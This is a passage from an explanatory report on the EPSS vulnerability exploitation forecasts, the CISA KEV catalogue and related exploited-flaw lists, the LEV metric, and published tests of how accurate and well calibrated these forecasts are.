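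With the settings fixed, they trained the final model on data from the year to 31 October 2022. They then reconstructed every CVE's features as of 1 December 2022 and used the model to score each CVE. They labelled a CVE "yes" if it had recorded activity between 1 and 30 December. They had also tried training on six months, two years and three years of data, but this made little difference.

Once a model is in service, software automatically collects the latest features each day, runs them through the trees and publishes a new probability for each CVE. The trees don't change until the developers train a new model.

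### Why there have been five versions

The table combines the history of versions 1 to 3 in the 2023 paper with Empirical Security's announcements of the last two.

| Version | Released | Main changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | Logistic regression with 16 features, covering the first 12 months after publication | Anyone could run it |
| 2 | February 2022 | Boosted trees with 1,164 features, covering the next 30 days; one central team produces daily scores | Users wanted forecasts for their next round of repairs, updated as exploits appeared |
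| 3 | March 2023 | More data partners, 1,477 features, more systematic tuning | Users wanted fewer false alarms |
| 4 | March 2025 | Attack records include malware and detections on individual computers; features include mentions on hundreds of websites | Version 3 had slowly become less accurate |
| 5 | June 2026 | Revised calibration and a better classifier for exploit code | Organisations use the probabilities in risk calculations |

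The biggest change in version 2 was dropping the 12-month forecast window. Version 1 had used 12 months because that was the only window all its data sources had in common, but a forecast about the first year of a flaw's life is of little use to a security team deciding what to fix this month. The move to central scoring also meant that companies could no longer score unpublished flaws. They could do this in version 1 by typing a flaw's details into a spreadsheet, but later versions cover only flaws with a public CVE entry.

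Version 4 changed the event that EPSS forecasts. Earlier versions relied on sensors that mostly monitor network traffic. Version 4 added data on malware and detections on individual computers, so "exploitation activity" now includes attacks that the older records would have missed. The data partners recorded activity against almost 8,000 CVEs in December 2022 and about 12,000 a month by March 2025. Some of the increase must come from looking in more places, so these figures don't show that attacks rose by 50%. For the same reason, a flaw's score can jump when a new version is released, even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

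Version 5 revised the calibration step, which converts the model's raw output into probabilities. For example, if attackers target only 20% of the flaws with a raw score of 30%, calibration can map 30% to 20% without changing the ranking of the flaws. The new exploit-code classifier works at an earlier stage and is better at identifying code repositories that signal a higher risk of attack.

Models like this become less accurate as software and attackers' habits change. FIRST's FAQ page sets a minimum of two model updates a year, but version 3 stayed in use for two years while its accuracy declined.

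### Forecasting without recent attack records

EPSS uses its partners' attack records only to train the model. It doesn't use recent detections of attacks on a flaw to score that flaw, so even one attacked every day last month doesn't automatically get a score near 100%. FIRST calls the score "pre-threat intelligence", meaning an estimate for use when there is no evidence of attacks yet. Anyone who has such evidence should go by that instead.

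FIRST gives two reasons for leaving the records out, one of which is statistical. Sensors can confirm attacks on a flaw but can't rule them out. When the developers tried adding recent attacks as a feature, it predicted future attacks so well that the other features had little effect on the scores. Any flaw without a recorded attack then got a very low score, including flaws that attackers were using undetected.

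The other reason is that some of the partners sell their attack data. If a score jumped whenever their sensors detected an attack, anyone could infer those detections from the free scores, and the partners would have less reason to share the data.

For example, suppose 100 flaws have identical features, and attackers use the same 10 every month and never touch the other 90. EPSS would give all 100 a probability of 10%, which is perfectly calibrated. A company with the sensor logs could instead give those 10 nearly 100% and the rest nearly zero.

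Some information about past attacks still enters the model. Version 3 used a CVE's presence in the KEV catalogue as a feature, on the reasoning that past exploitation might affect future attacks. References and Twitter mentions also carry some of this information, since they tend to increase once attacks make the news. The KEV catalogue is public, so using it doesn't reveal anyone's commercial data. It listed only 866 CVEs at the time, far fewer than attackers were using, so absence from it was weak evidence of safety. A listing could attract attackers, or it could lead defenders to fix the flaw and make it less useful to attackers, so FIRST lets the data determine the direction of the effect.

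Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* looked at six months of additions to the catalogue and found that 89% of the movement in scores after a listing came within the first three days. Nucleus sells vulnerability-management software and presents this as a weakness of EPSS. But exploit code and press coverage often appear in the same few days, so the listing can't explain all of the movement.

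### Several flaws on one machine

The earlier estimate for a server with three open flaws came from a simple rule. The chance that attackers use at least one of several flaws is one minus the chance that they use none:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \prod_{i}(1-p_i)$$

Risk Based Prioritization's *Grouped EPSS* gives the example of a machine with three flaws, scored at 10%, 20% and 15%. The chance that attackers use none of them is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 61.2%, so the chance that they use at least one is 38.8%.

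Multiplying the probabilities assumes that an attack on one flaw makes an attack on another neither more nor less likely. That is doubtful for flaws in the same product, because criminals may add exploits for several of them to a toolkit at once. The chance that at least one of the three flaws is attacked would be 45% if the attacks never overlapped, but only 20%, the same as for the most likely flaw alone, if they overlapped as much as possible.

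The assumption that attacks are independent matters far more when there are many flaws. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* takes an organisation with 100 flaws at 5% each and calculates a 99.4% chance of at least one attack. If the flaws were always attacked together, the chance would be 5%. The true chance is presumably somewhere in between, but EPSS publishes nothing about how attacks on different flaws are correlated.

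According to guidance from the US health agency CMS, an EPSS score is the probability that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit a flaw on some system somewhere. So the 99.4% is the chance of an attempt anywhere in the world to use at least one of those 100 flaws. The chance of an attempt on this particular organisation could be much lower, and depends on things EPSS has no data on, such as whether its machines can be reached from the internet.

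### Free scores from a closed model

FIRST set up a special interest group for EPSS in 2020, and by 2023 it had about 170 members from companies, universities and governments. The 30-day window and the push for fewer false alarms in version 3 came from its members.

The attack records come from companies that collect them for their own business. JupiterOne's *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits* names eight data partners, including the original four, Cisco and the networking company F5. FIRST says several of them asked the developers not to share the data, and it doesn't share the model or the code either. Version 1's equation was public, so outsiders could calculate a score, but they couldn't refit the coefficients because the attack records were private.

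CERT/CC objected to this arrangement in 2022. Its critic, a member of the interest group, reported that ordinary members had no more access to the code and data than anyone reading the website. The group had no formal votes or oversight powers, and the scores could disappear if a couple of key people left or began charging. FIRST's own statements match the criticisms about access. The critic still saw a use for the scores, and recommended that organisations with networks like the data providers' use a high EPSS score as an input to SSVC, a decision tree the critic had helped create.

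EPSS has since gained a corporate sponsor, Empirical Security, which trains the model and generates the scores that FIRST publishes. The company's chief data scientist, Jay Jacobs, is also the lead data scientist for EPSS and co-chairs the interest group. In *Supporting EPSS*, the company promises to keep the daily scores free, and it charges for hourly updates and support. The sponsorship makes a sudden shutdown less likely than when volunteers ran the project in their spare time, but it leaves one company in control of a forecast that over 100 security vendors build into their products. FIRST now calls the interest group a User Special Interest Group. The group's stated goals are to explain EPSS, help people use it and provide a forum for criticism, but not to approve the model.

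Outsiders with their own attack records can still check the forecasts without seeing inside the model. The daily files give each CVE's probability and percentile, and past files can be downloaded, so outsiders can compare their records with what EPSS predicted at the time. CERT/CC recommends that organisations do this before relying on the scores, since the sensors may be in networks very unlike their own.

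FIRST doesn't sort the scores into bands such as "high" and "low". In *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, Romanosky and Jacobs argue that any cut-off would be arbitrary and would separate flaws with almost identical probabilities. They recommend quoting the probability first, with the percentile beside it. In March 2022, a flaw with a 10% chance of attack ranked at about the 88th percentile.

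### What made the forecasts possible

EPSS depends on seven inputs, and only the modelling software is easy to obtain off the shelf:

1. **A public list of units.** The CVE list includes the flaws that nobody attacks, and its identifiers let the developers join records from unrelated sources.
2. **Dated facts about every unit.** The developers can reconstruct what was public about each flaw on any past day.
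3. **Automatic detection.** Sensors log attacks every day in many places, without anyone having to decide that an attack is worth reporting.
4. **Plenty of events.** Attackers target thousands of different CVEs a month, enough to fit a model with over a thousand features and to test it on a single month.
5. **Owners willing to share.** Companies donate valuable records because the published scores don't reveal them.
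6. **A short window.** Each forecast can be checked after 30 days, so the developers can find out quickly when a model has gone stale.
7. **Modelling software and people to run it.** Boosted trees are a standard tool, but somebody has to maintain the data feeds, retrain the model and publish the scores every day.

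## What do lists of known exploited flaws record, and what do they miss?

The attack records behind EPSS are private, so security teams mostly rely on published lists to learn which flaws attackers have already used. The best known, CISA's KEV catalogue, began in November 2021 and had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists each flaw's CVE identifier, the affected product, the date CISA added the flaw, the action to take and the deadline for federal agencies to take it. It also records whether CISA knows of ransomware groups using the flaw. It doesn't give the number of attacks or the date of the first one. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) points out that the date a flaw was added doesn't show when attacks began.

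### Getting into the catalogue

CISA adds a flaw to its known-exploited list only if the flaw has a CVE identifier, a clear remedy and reliable evidence of exploitation. That evidence can include attacks on honeypots and attempts that failed because the machine didn't have the flaw. The attacker must have meant to succeed, so scanning, security research and a published proof of concept don't count. CISA doesn't always publish its evidence. SecurityWeek found no public reports of attacks for some entries, although CISA told the publication that attackers had used every listed flaw in the real world.

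Each test keeps out some flaws that attackers are using. A flaw can't get onto the list if nobody has catalogued it or if it has no remedy yet, although removing an unsupported product from the network counts as a remedy. The list also covers only systems relevant to the US government or critical infrastructure, according to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper (Mell and Spring, 2025).

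Entries can change after CISA adds them. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* tracks CISA's catalogue and two European lists. Between 21 October and 24 November 2026, it logged 46 additions, two edits and two removals. CISA keeps old versions of its files, but the two European agencies publish no history, so anyone testing an old forecast against today's European lists can't tell what they contained when the forecast was made.

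### The duty to fix listed flaws

CISA (2021) launched the catalogue with Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which required federal civilian agencies to fix every listed flaw by its deadline. CISA urged businesses and state and local governments to do the same. Deadlines were usually within two weeks, though some of the first entries allowed six months. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive set no penalties for missing a deadline.

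On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a replacement, Directive 26-04. Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reproduces its text, which revokes the 2021 directive but keeps the catalogue and its three tests. The deadline for each flaw on each machine now depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
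- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the machine?

The security company Tenable explains that the 16 combinations of answers fall into five tiers. A listed flaw that gives an attacker total control is in the strictest tier, and the agency must fix it within three days and check whether an attacker has already got in. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. Agencies must meet the full timetable from 7 December 2026.

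The new directive sets deadlines for unlisted flaws too, so agencies can no longer ignore a flaw just because CISA hasn't seen an attack. Its questions resemble those in SSVC, and none requires a probability estimate.

### What other lists add

KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 flaws added to CISA's catalogue between 1 January and 27 November 2026, compared with 224 in the same part of 2025. Other lists are growing faster. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, combines CISA's catalogue with two European lists and one from the security company VulnCheck. It counted 674 flaws that first appeared on any of the four lists in the first eight months of 2026. CISA added 203 flaws in those months, so at least 471 of the 674 (about 70%) were not among its additions.

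Attacks on OpenEMR, a free health records system, show how a flaw can be on one list and not another. OpenEMR's developers estimate that 100,000 medical providers use it. In November 2026, VulnCheck put deliberately vulnerable copies online in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the first attacks came within a day of VulnCheck publishing a batch of the flaws. Over 23 days, the company recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight CVEs, in which intruders stole database passwords and installed back doors.

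VulnCheck automatically added all eight to its own free list. None was in CISA's catalogue when Baines wrote on 4 December. CISA's rules accept attacks on decoys as evidence, so that can't be why the eight were missing. CISA may have considered the software outside its scope, or it may not have reviewed the flaws yet. VulnCheck sells data on attacks and has an interest in showing that the official list is incomplete, but its account is specific enough for others to check.

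The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, and the targets were decoys. A hospital running OpenEMR would still want to know about them, but the addition of eight more flaws to a list is little help in estimating how much damage attackers are doing.

### How the base rate depends on the definition

The measured share of flaws that attackers exploit can vary more than sixtyfold, depending on the event, the population and the time window.

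| Event | Population | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA lists the flaw | 38,368 CVEs published March to December 2025 and not listed by day 30 | The next 180 days | 0.10% |
| CISA lists the flaw | About 260,000 CVEs | Any time up to December 2024 | 0.5% |
| VulnCheck finds evidence of exploitation | Recent CVEs | 2026 figure | About 1.4% |
| EPSS partners record any activity | 192,035 CVEs | December 2022 only | About 4% |
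| EPSS partners record any activity | 192,035 CVEs | July 2016 to December 2022 | 6.4% |

The lowest figure comes from Martinuz and Ceravolo, who started their window 30 days after publication. By then, CISA had already listed 92 flaws from the same group, compared with 40 over the next 180 days, so a forecaster who waits a month for better information misses most of the events. Starting the window at publication would raise the base rate from 0.10% to 0.34%.

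VulnCheck's figure, which Clubic reported in November 2026, is higher than CISA's partly because VulnCheck's list has a wider scope. The gap is larger than it looks in the table, because flaws published in 2026 have had less time to attract attackers. Only 231 of CISA's additions that year had 2026 identifiers, which is about 0.2% of the more than 100,000 new CVEs. That is a seventh of VulnCheck's figure, if VulnCheck's figure also refers to the year's new flaws. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck figure of about 1% for flaws that AI tools had found.

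The EPSS figures are higher still because EPSS counts a flaw as exploited after one logged attempt. No analyst judges the evidence, and there is no way to exclude attempts by researchers. The 6.4% figure also covers six and a half years of attacks, including many on old flaws.

A forecast that is well calibrated for one of these events would be badly wrong for another. Suppose a model correctly predicted that 4% of flaws would show the exploitation activity EPSS counts in a given month. Someone who checked that forecast against CISA's new listings would conclude that it was far too high.

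### Precise but incomplete

The list can also serve as a rule for what to fix. Jacobs and colleagues tested a hypothetical policy of fixing only the flaws in the KEV catalogue on 1 December 2022. The policy's efficiency, the share of listed flaws that had recorded exploitation activity in the next 30 days, was 53.2%, compared with about 4% for flaws picked at random. But almost 8,000 flaws had activity in that period, and the catalogue contained only 5.9% of them.

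Fixing every flaw with an exploit in Metasploit, the attack-simulation toolkit, would have done better on both measures than fixing every flaw in the catalogue, with an efficiency of 60.5% and a coverage of 14.9%. Metasploit had exploits for about twice as many flaws as the catalogue listed. The existence of a Metasploit exploit therefore predicted the next month's exploitation activity better than a listing in the catalogue, which records confirmed exploitation.

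This comparison is somewhat unfair to CISA. It counts a flaw that one researcher probed once the same as a flaw that criminals used to shut down hospitals. The sensors may also have missed attacks on some listed flaws with no recorded activity, such as those in phones. Attackers may have stopped using others, which CISA normally keeps on the list.

An entry in the catalogue is good evidence that attackers have used a flaw. A flaw may be missing because attackers haven't used it, because nobody noticed that they had, or because it didn't meet one of the catalogue's other criteria. Labelling every missing flaw as unexploited would train a model to treat many attacked flaws as safe, and using the same labels to test the model would count some correct warnings as false alarms. A database of AI incidents has the same limitation, because it can't include harms that nobody reported.

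### Estimating what the lists have missed

Mell and Spring proposed a metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), to estimate how many exploited flaws a list should contain. LEV uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that sensors have already recorded an attack on it. Spring, who works at CISA, also wrote CERT/CC's 2022 critique of EPSS.

The calculation splits the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows. The chance that the flaw got through all of them without recorded activity is the chance that it got through the first, times the chance that it got through the second given that it got through the first, and so on:

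$$P(\text{none in } t \text{ windows}) = P(N_1) \times P(N_2 \mid N_1) \times \cdots \times P(N_t \mid N_1,\ldots,N_{t-1})$$

Here $N_i$ means no recorded activity in window $i$. This much is true of any series of events. Mell and Spring then replace each term with one minus the EPSS score on the first day of that window, and subtract the product from one:

$$LEV = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1 - EPSS_i)$$

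If the last window is shorter than 30 days, they scale its score down in proportion.

Their main example is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin for customer support. By 12 December 2024, it had been public for 20 windows. Its score was zero in the first three, rose to a peak of 0.16 in January 2024 and then settled at about 0.05. The last window had lasted only 21 days, so its score of 0.08 became 0.06. Grouping equal scores together gives:

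$$LEV = 1 - 0.95^8 \times 0.94^4 \times 0.96 \times 0.92 \times 0.90 \times 0.87 \times 0.84 \approx 0.70$$

This estimate puts the chance that sensors have recorded an attack on the flaw at 70%, even though the chance in any one month was never above 16%.

### Is LEV a lower bound?

Mell and Spring write the formula with a "greater than or equal to" sign because they believe the true probability is at least as high as LEV. They argue that EPSS ignores past attacks, and that a flaw is more likely to be attacked again once attackers have shown that it can be exploited and built a tool for it. EPSS scores are therefore too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited, so LEV should be too low as well.

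The argument doesn't fit the formula. Each term in the product is the chance that a flaw has no recorded activity in a window, given that it has had none so far. The terms are therefore accurate if EPSS is accurate for flaws with no history of attacks, even if it is too low for flaws that have one.

If an EPSS score is the probability that a flaw with no recorded attacks will be exploited, LEV is exactly right. But if the score is an average over all flaws with the same features, including those that attackers use regularly, it is too high for flaws they have not yet used, which makes LEV too high as well.

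The earlier example of attackers who return to the same flaws every month shows how large the error could be. If 100 flaws have identical features and attackers always target the same five, a calibrated score is 5% for each flaw. After 20 windows, LEV gives every flaw a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, which implies that attackers have used 64 of the 100 when they have used only five.

The second reading matches how the developers built EPSS. They trained it on all CVEs, including those with past attacks, and compared its scores with later activity across the whole CVE list. Version 3 reduces the error by using KEV listing as a feature, but the KEV catalogue contained few of the attacked flaws.

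Attackers seem to return to the same flaws. Of the 12,243 CVEs with recorded activity in six and a half years, almost 8,000 were active in December 2022 alone. If attackers picked new targets each month, the total would be much larger than one month's count. Some data partners joined partway through, so the records probably miss flaws that attackers used only in the early years, but the overlap is still hard to explain if activity in each month is independent.

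Real attacks are less regular than in that example, so LEV's error will usually be smaller. For CVE-2023-1730, calibrated scores guarantee only that the chance of at least one recorded attack is at least 16%, the highest monthly score. Raising that to 70% requires an assumption about how attacks in different months are related.

### Testing LEV against the records

Adding up LEV for many flaws gives the expected number of them with recorded exploitation. Mell and Spring did this on 16 January 2025 for four groups, each including the one above it. The last column shows the share for only the flaws that each row adds, calculated by subtraction.

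| Published since | CVEs | Expected exploited | Share | Share among added flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2023 | 66,125 | 1,006 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 February 2022 | 94,440 | 4,410 | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 14 April 2021 | 112,754 | 9,791 | 8.7% | 29.4% |
| Any date | 273,979 | 39,925 | 14.6% | 18.7% |

Mell and Spring note that 4.7% is close to an earlier estimate of 5%. They attribute the rise partly to age, since older flaws have had more time to attract attacks, and warn that older EPSS versions are less accurate. But age can't easily explain the last column, because the flaws added in the second row were, on average, less than three times as old as those in the first, while their estimated share is eight times as high.

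The first three dates in the table are the release dates of EPSS versions 3, 2 and 1. Version 1 scores estimated the chance of exploitation over 12 months, but LEV treats each one as covering 30 days. A flaw that kept a version 1 score of 10% for ten 30-day windows would get a LEV of 65% from those scores alone. This mismatch probably accounts for much of the implausible 29.4%.

The total of 39,925 for all dates is also hard to accept as a minimum. EPSS's partners had recorded activity against 12,243 CVEs by the end of 2022. If the total were a minimum, they would have had to record activity against nearly 28,000 more in about two years, over twice as many as in the previous six and a half years.

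Missing data, by contrast, lowers LEV's estimates. EPSS has no scores from before April 2021, so LEV leaves out any earlier attacks on older flaws. Its estimate for an individual old flaw could therefore be too high or too low.

Mell and Spring also compared LEV with CISA's KEV catalogue and found that even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 contained less than 60% of the catalogue's entries. They argue that this isn't necessarily a fault, because there are so many low-probability flaws that attackers will use some of them. That is fair, and it also means that LEV can't replace a list of confirmed attacks.

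The opposite mismatch is harder to interpret. Several hundred flaws had a LEV of almost 1, and many were missing from the lists of exploited flaws that Mell and Spring tested. CISA might not know about the attacks, or the flaws might be outside its scope. But Mell and Spring acknowledge that the scores could be too high, or that the formula's assumption that the windows are independent could be wrong. This comparison can't distinguish an overestimate by LEV from a gap in the catalogue, so LEV can't be used to measure how complete the catalogue is until someone has tested LEV.

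They also suggest ranking each flaw by its EPSS score or its LEV value, whichever is higher, and giving any flaw in the KEV catalogue a value of 1. This is a reasonable way to make sure that old targets get fixed, but the result isn't a forecast, because nearly half of the KEV flaws had no recorded activity in the month that Jacobs and colleagues tested.

Mell and Spring give no accuracy figures for LEV and describe its margin of error as unknown. To measure it, they asked companies for the date of the first observed attack, if any, on each of a large set of CVEs, including many that attackers had never used. No public dataset had this information.

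## How accurate are exploitation forecasts?

Only the developers of EPSS can test it against the private attack records they use to train it. Outsiders have to test its daily scores against public lists of exploited flaws, which cover far fewer attacks. EPSS looks very accurate in the developers' tests and much less accurate in most outside tests.

### Version 3 in December 2022

Jacobs and colleagues scored every CVE as of 1 December 2022 and then checked which ones had exploitation activity by 30 December. Reducing the score cut-off usually raises coverage but lowers efficiency. Plotting efficiency against coverage at every cut-off gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it measures the quality of the whole ranking. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the base rate, roughly 0.04 in this test, for a random one.

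| Ranking | Area under the curve | Cut-off | Efficiency | Coverage | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS v3 | 0.7795 | 0.36 | 78.5% | 67.8% | 3.5% |
| EPSS v2 | 0.429 | 0.16 | 45.5% | 44.8% | 4.0% |
| EPSS v1 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 43.0% | 31.1% | 2.9% |
| CVSS v3 | 0.051 | 9.7 | 6.5% | 32.3% | 13.7% |

The cut-offs in the table maximise F1, the harmonic mean of efficiency and coverage, which is high only when both are high. At 0.36, version 3 selected about 6,700 flaws. About 5,300 of these were attacked, and it missed about 2,500 other attacked flaws. An organisation that can fix more flaws would do better with a lower cut-off. The median company fixes close to 15% of its open flaws in a month. When each rule selected about 15% of all flaws, version 3 covered 90.4% of the attacked flaws, version 2 covered 69.9% and CVSS covered 33.5%.

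The efficiency, coverage and effort in the CVSS row imply a base rate of about 2.8%, which doesn't quite match the other rows. The CVSS row may cover only flaws with an official version 3 severity score. Even so, severity predicts exploitation little better than chance.

Jacobs and colleagues describe the rise from 0.429 to 0.7795 as an 82% improvement. This probably overstates the improvement, because the developers trained version 2 on older records from fewer data partners, while version 3 learned from the same set of sensors that supplied the test results.

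The test also provides little evidence about whether EPSS can predict which flaws attackers will use for the first time. Attackers seem to return to the same flaws, so many of the December targets had probably been attacked before. Weather forecasters often compare a model with the simple rule that tomorrow will be like today. The equivalent rule here is that attackers will use the same flaws as last month. Jacobs and colleagues don't report how well that rule would have done, or how well EPSS did on flaws with no earlier attacks.

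### Why scores from different years can't be compared

When Empirical Security announced version 5, it compared the model with version 4 on data from 4 May 2026. Version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1. The company says only that the measure rewards ranking exploited flaws above the rest, but the score for random guessing suggests that it is again the area under the precision-recall curve, with a base rate of about 2.5%.

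Version 3's 0.7795 is higher than either figure, but this doesn't show that EPSS has got worse, because the area depends on the base rate as well as on the model. Suppose a rule catches 70% of attacked flaws and wrongly selects 1% of the others. Its efficiency is 74% with a base rate of 4% but only 64% with a base rate of 2.5%, although it is just as good at telling the two groups apart.

Version 4 also changed the event that the models predict by adding malware and detections on individual computers. The records may have changed again before the version 5 test. Its base rate of 2.5% among 318,000 CVEs means that about 8,000 were attacked, whereas Empirical Security reported about 12,000 a month in March 2025. It seems unlikely that attackers gave up a third of their targets in a year, so a change in the data sources or counting rules probably explains at least some of the fall.

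Even in a same-day comparison, some of version 5's lead over version 4 may come from newer training data instead of a better method. Version 4 was almost 14 months old in May 2026, and version 3 had lost some accuracy as it aged. Retraining version 4's design on version 5's data would separate the two effects.

### Are the probabilities right?

Version 3 had a Brier score of 0.0162, which Jacobs and colleagues call "objectively very low". But a forecaster who gave every flaw a probability of 4% would have scored about 0.039. The usual way to compare the two is a skill score, which is 0 for a forecast no better than the constant one and 1 for a perfect forecast:

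$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{0.0162}{0.039} \approx 0.58$$

Version 3's error was about 58% lower than that of a forecaster who knew only the base rate. This is a large improvement, but the figure reflects both good ranking and good calibration.

To check calibration separately, Jacobs and colleagues sorted the flaws into bins by predicted probability and plotted the share of each bin that had exploitation activity. A well-calibrated model's points lie on a diagonal line. The researchers judged by eye that version 3's line was very close to the diagonal.

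Nearly all the flaws have low scores, and the plot can't show much about how accurate those scores are. The paper's other figures imply that about 178,000 of the 192,035 flaws scored below 0.088, and that about 1,400 of these, or 0.8%, had exploitation activity in December. If EPSS had given them an average of 0.4% or 1.6%, it would have been wrong by a factor of two, but the point on the plot would have moved by less than a hundredth of the plot's width. A company with 1,000 such flaws would expect attackers somewhere to use 4 of them at the lower average and 16 at the higher. Logarithmic axes would make such errors visible, because they give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%.

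ReversingLabs reports that in a study by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST, attackers exploited about 80% of the flaws with a score above 0.6. A calibrated model could produce any figure between 60% and 100%, so this result is only weak evidence that the scores are calibrated. Empirical Security says version 5's probabilities are closer to the observed rates than version 4's, but gives no figures for either.

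### An outside test on new flaws

Martinuz and Ceravolo tested whether EPSS or CVSS better predicts which new flaws CISA will later add to its KEV catalogue. They used each system's scores from 30 days after a flaw's publication to select 5% of the flaws, then counted how many of those CISA listed in the following 180 days.

Freezing the scores matters because EPSS scores tend to rise once attacks become news. Testing today's scores against last year's attacks would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) warns that tests of exploit prediction often use later information in this way. Martinuz and Ceravolo took the old scores from archived files and excluded flaws that CISA had already listed by day 30. All the scores came from EPSS version 4.

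| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible flaws | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each system selected | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| CVSS range, depending on how ties are broken | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Expected from random selection | 2 | 0.6 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

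The range in the CVSS results comes from ties. CVSS has only 101 possible scores, and 3,743 flaws in the 2025 group scored 9.8. Flaws with higher scores took 241 of the 1,919 places, which left 1,678 places for the 3,743 tied flaws.

Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties in favor of the flaws published earliest, then calculated the best and worst results that any other choice could have produced. Even the best choice would have caught only 9 of the 40 listed flaws, so EPSS's lead in 2025 doesn't depend on the tie-break.

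In early 2026, the way ties were broken affected the CVSS result. Flaws tied at 9.8 filled 589 of the 758 CVSS places, earliest first, and the places ran out among those published on 11 February. Three tied flaws that CISA later listed were published before then and got places, but a fourth, published on 11 March, did not. Choosing at random among the tied flaws would have given CVSS an average of 2.6 catches, slightly fewer than EPSS.

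The 2025 result is unlikely to be luck. EPSS caught 14 listed flaws that CVSS missed, and CVSS caught 3 that EPSS missed. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time, assuming the flaws are independent. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran no significance tests because that assumption may be false. The 2026 group is too small to show a decline. If EPSS still caught 40% of listed flaws on average, it would catch three or fewer out of 11 about 30% of the time.

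The 2025 results were similar when other shares of the flaws were selected. At 10%, EPSS caught 20 and CVSS caught 9. At 1%, EPSS caught 8 and CVSS caught 5, though CVSS could have caught 9 if ties had been broken in its favor. In early 2026, EPSS caught no more at 10% than at 5%.

The CVSS results also depend on who supplied the scores. Most came from software makers and other organisations outside the NVD. Without those scores, CVSS caught only one of the 40 listed flaws in 2025 and none of the 11 in 2026.

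The scores for CVE-2025-68613 changed considerably in three weeks. Seven days after publication, it had a CVSS severity score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS score of 0.035, and both systems selected it. By day 30, the NVD had scored its severity at 8.8, too low for the CVSS selection, while its EPSS score had risen to 0.638. CISA added it to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in March 2026.

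### How the outcome record changes the result

In the developers' test, 78.5% of the flaws that EPSS version 3 selected had exploitation activity. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 test, CISA later listed only 0.83% of the flaws that EPSS selected. Most of this gap comes from how the tests counted exploitation. The developers' test used attacks recorded by sensors, which cover far more flaws than CISA's list does. Attackers may well have used many of the selected flaws that CISA never listed.

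Both records have drawbacks as tests of a forecast. A forecast can score well on the sensor records by predicting attempts that harm nobody. CISA's entries rest on better evidence, but 40 events is a small sample.

VulnCheck's list is a possible compromise. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 4,599 flaws on it, compared with 1,513 in CISA's catalogue. But one of VulnCheck's sources is the Shadowserver Foundation, which also supplies attack records to EPSS, so the list isn't a fully independent check.

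EPSS and CISA's KEV catalogue can also differ because of the kind of attack involved. runZero's *KEVology*, by a former chief of CISA's KEV section, finds that only 32% of the flaws in the catalogue give an attacker immediate initial access to a system. Attackers presumably use many of the others once they are already inside a network, where sensors at its edge are less likely to detect the activity. EPSS could therefore be correct in predicting that its sensors will detect little activity against a flaw that CISA has good reason to list. Risk Based Prioritization's *EPSS and CISA KEV* similarly defends EPSS, noting that it relies on automated data while CISA relies on human judgement.

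### Low scores before a listing

Critics of EPSS often point to flaws that had low scores when CISA added them to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Koscinski and colleagues looked up the monthly EPSS scores from before each listing for all 1,226 flaws then in the catalogue. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5, and 22.4% had no score before they were listed.

Other analyses report the same pattern. *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV* (Parla, 2024) examined severe flaws that CISA listed as exploited after EPSS version 3 came out. According to ReversingLabs' *EPSS is not foolproof*, Parla found that EPSS gave warning in some cases but not in many others. *FORGE* (2026) cites a later analysis by Gordeychik that confirms the pattern over time.

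Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* replies that no single event can show a probability to be wrong. Neither can a set of events chosen because they happened. In the December 2022 test, about 178,000 flaws had scores below 0.088 and about 1,400 of them were attacked, so a low probability was correct for the group. A critic who looked only at the attacked flaws would count 1,400 failures. To test the probabilities, the critic also needs to count the flaws with similar scores that nobody attacked.

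Koscinski and colleagues' figures also come mostly from older versions. The catalogue already had 866 entries when the version 3 developers collected their data, so CISA had listed about 70% of the 1,226 flaws before version 3 was in use. Because the researchers used one score a month, they could also have missed a rise in the last few weeks before a listing.

These replies defend the calibration of EPSS, but a calibrated forecast can still be of little use if it doesn't separate the flaws that attackers will use from the rest. JupiterOne accepts that EPSS will give some attacked flaws very low scores and argues for comparing it with practical alternatives, as Martinuz and Ceravolo's test does. In that test, EPSS missed 24 of the 40 flaws in 2025, so the critics are right that it misses most future listings at that budget, but it still caught three times as many as CVSS.

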